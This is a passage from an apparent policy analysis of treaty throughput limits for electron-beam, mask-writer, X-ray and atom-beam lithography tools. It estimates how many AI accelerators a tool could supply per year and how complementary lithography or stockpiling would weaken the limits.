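A tool that runs 7,000 hours a year at 0.1 wafer-layers per hour patterns 700 wafer-layers. If each wafer needs 20 layers, the tool completes 35 wafers. These contain about 2,200 H100-size chips, half of which work, so the tool can supply about 1,100 accelerators a year. Nine such tools would make the yardstick output.

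This allowance is generous compared with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The tool would exceed that limit in less than a week. But a yield of 10% would reduce its output to 220 accelerators a year. If it could make only 16 nm-class chips of the V100's design, a year's output at 50% yield would match about 140 H100s.

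A limit near 0.1 has the advantage of falling in a gap between existing machines. Even if JEOL's JBX-A9 could use its maximum current of 400 nA on the reference job, its rating would be only 0.07. The FLX-1200 reached 0.7, and a single Canon station exceeds 20. Moving the limit anywhere between 0.07 and 0.7 would therefore affect few machines, though Multibeam's is one of them.

Multi-beam mask writers also fall in this gap. Platzgummer and colleagues planned first production machines with a beam current of up to 1 µA, enough for about 0.17 wafer-layers per hour if the machines could write on full-size wafers. The machines are built for masks, but the team used the prototype to make test exposures on 150 mm silicon wafers. They also see potential for writing imprint templates, so registering these machines would help a treaty body follow the supply of templates even if nobody used the machines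 on wafers.

Complementary lithography and stockpiling both weaken the limit. In complementary lithography, an electron-beam writer only cuts lines that a scanner has printed, so it might pattern four layers of each wafer instead of 20, at 5% coverage instead of 30%.

| Use of an electron-beam tool rated at 0.1 | Accelerators in one year | Accelerators in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full layers | 1,100 | 11,000 |
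| 4 cut layers, beams sweep the whole wafer | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| 4 cut layers, beams skip blank areas | Up to 33,000 | Up to 330,000 |

The figures in the last row leave out the time the beams need to settle between cuts. On a machine with 18 columns, a settling time of a tenth of a microsecond per cut would reduce the yearly figure to about 6,500. Still, a single tool at the limit could come close to or exceed the yardstick output.

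To keep each tool below 1,100 accelerators a year in these uses, drafters would have to lower the limit to 0.02 for a sweeping writer and about 0.003 for one that skips blank areas. Those limits would start to affect ordinary laboratory writers. A more precise solution is to rate electron-beam tools on a second reference job, a cut layer with 5% coverage, and apply the result only where the owner also has access to a suitable scanner. The older, non-immersion scanners that the American overlay rule leaves out would have to count as suitable.

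Preventing stockpiling requires a different adjustment. If the treaty is meant to stop one tool from making more than 1,100 accelerators over ten years, the limit has to be 0.01 rather than 0.1. Drafters could instead keep 0.1 as the limit for inspections and require a simple declaration for tools at 0.01 or above, so that a slow tool would be on record long before its output accumulated.

### X-ray and atom-beam tools

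A rule that named only imprint and electron-beam tools would miss machines that form patterns in other ways. These include X-ray tools, which expose the resist with much shorter wavelengths than ordinary scanners use, and atom-beam tools, which would use a stream of uncharged atoms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's main lithography entry already covers X-ray and optical steppers and scanners with wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, whatever their overlay. The entry also lists electron beams for writing on chips, and ion and laser beams for making masks, but it does not list atom beams.

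Drafters could add nanoimprint and electron-beam tools to the list, but they would have to update it again when someone invented another type. A broader definition, such as any machine that can form a circuit pattern on a wafer, would cover new types from the start. The resolution, overlay and throughput limits would then determine which machines owners had to register.

Wafer-layers per hour would work for all of these machines, since it does not depend on how they form the pattern. The physical ceilings would need new calculations. For an X-ray tool, the ceiling would depend on the power that reaches the wafer and the sensitivity of the resist. An atom beam carries no electric current, so an inspector would have to measure the flow of atoms. Until a treaty body had worked out a method for a new type of tool, it could register every tool of that type and release the slow ones after a supervised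 run of the reference job.
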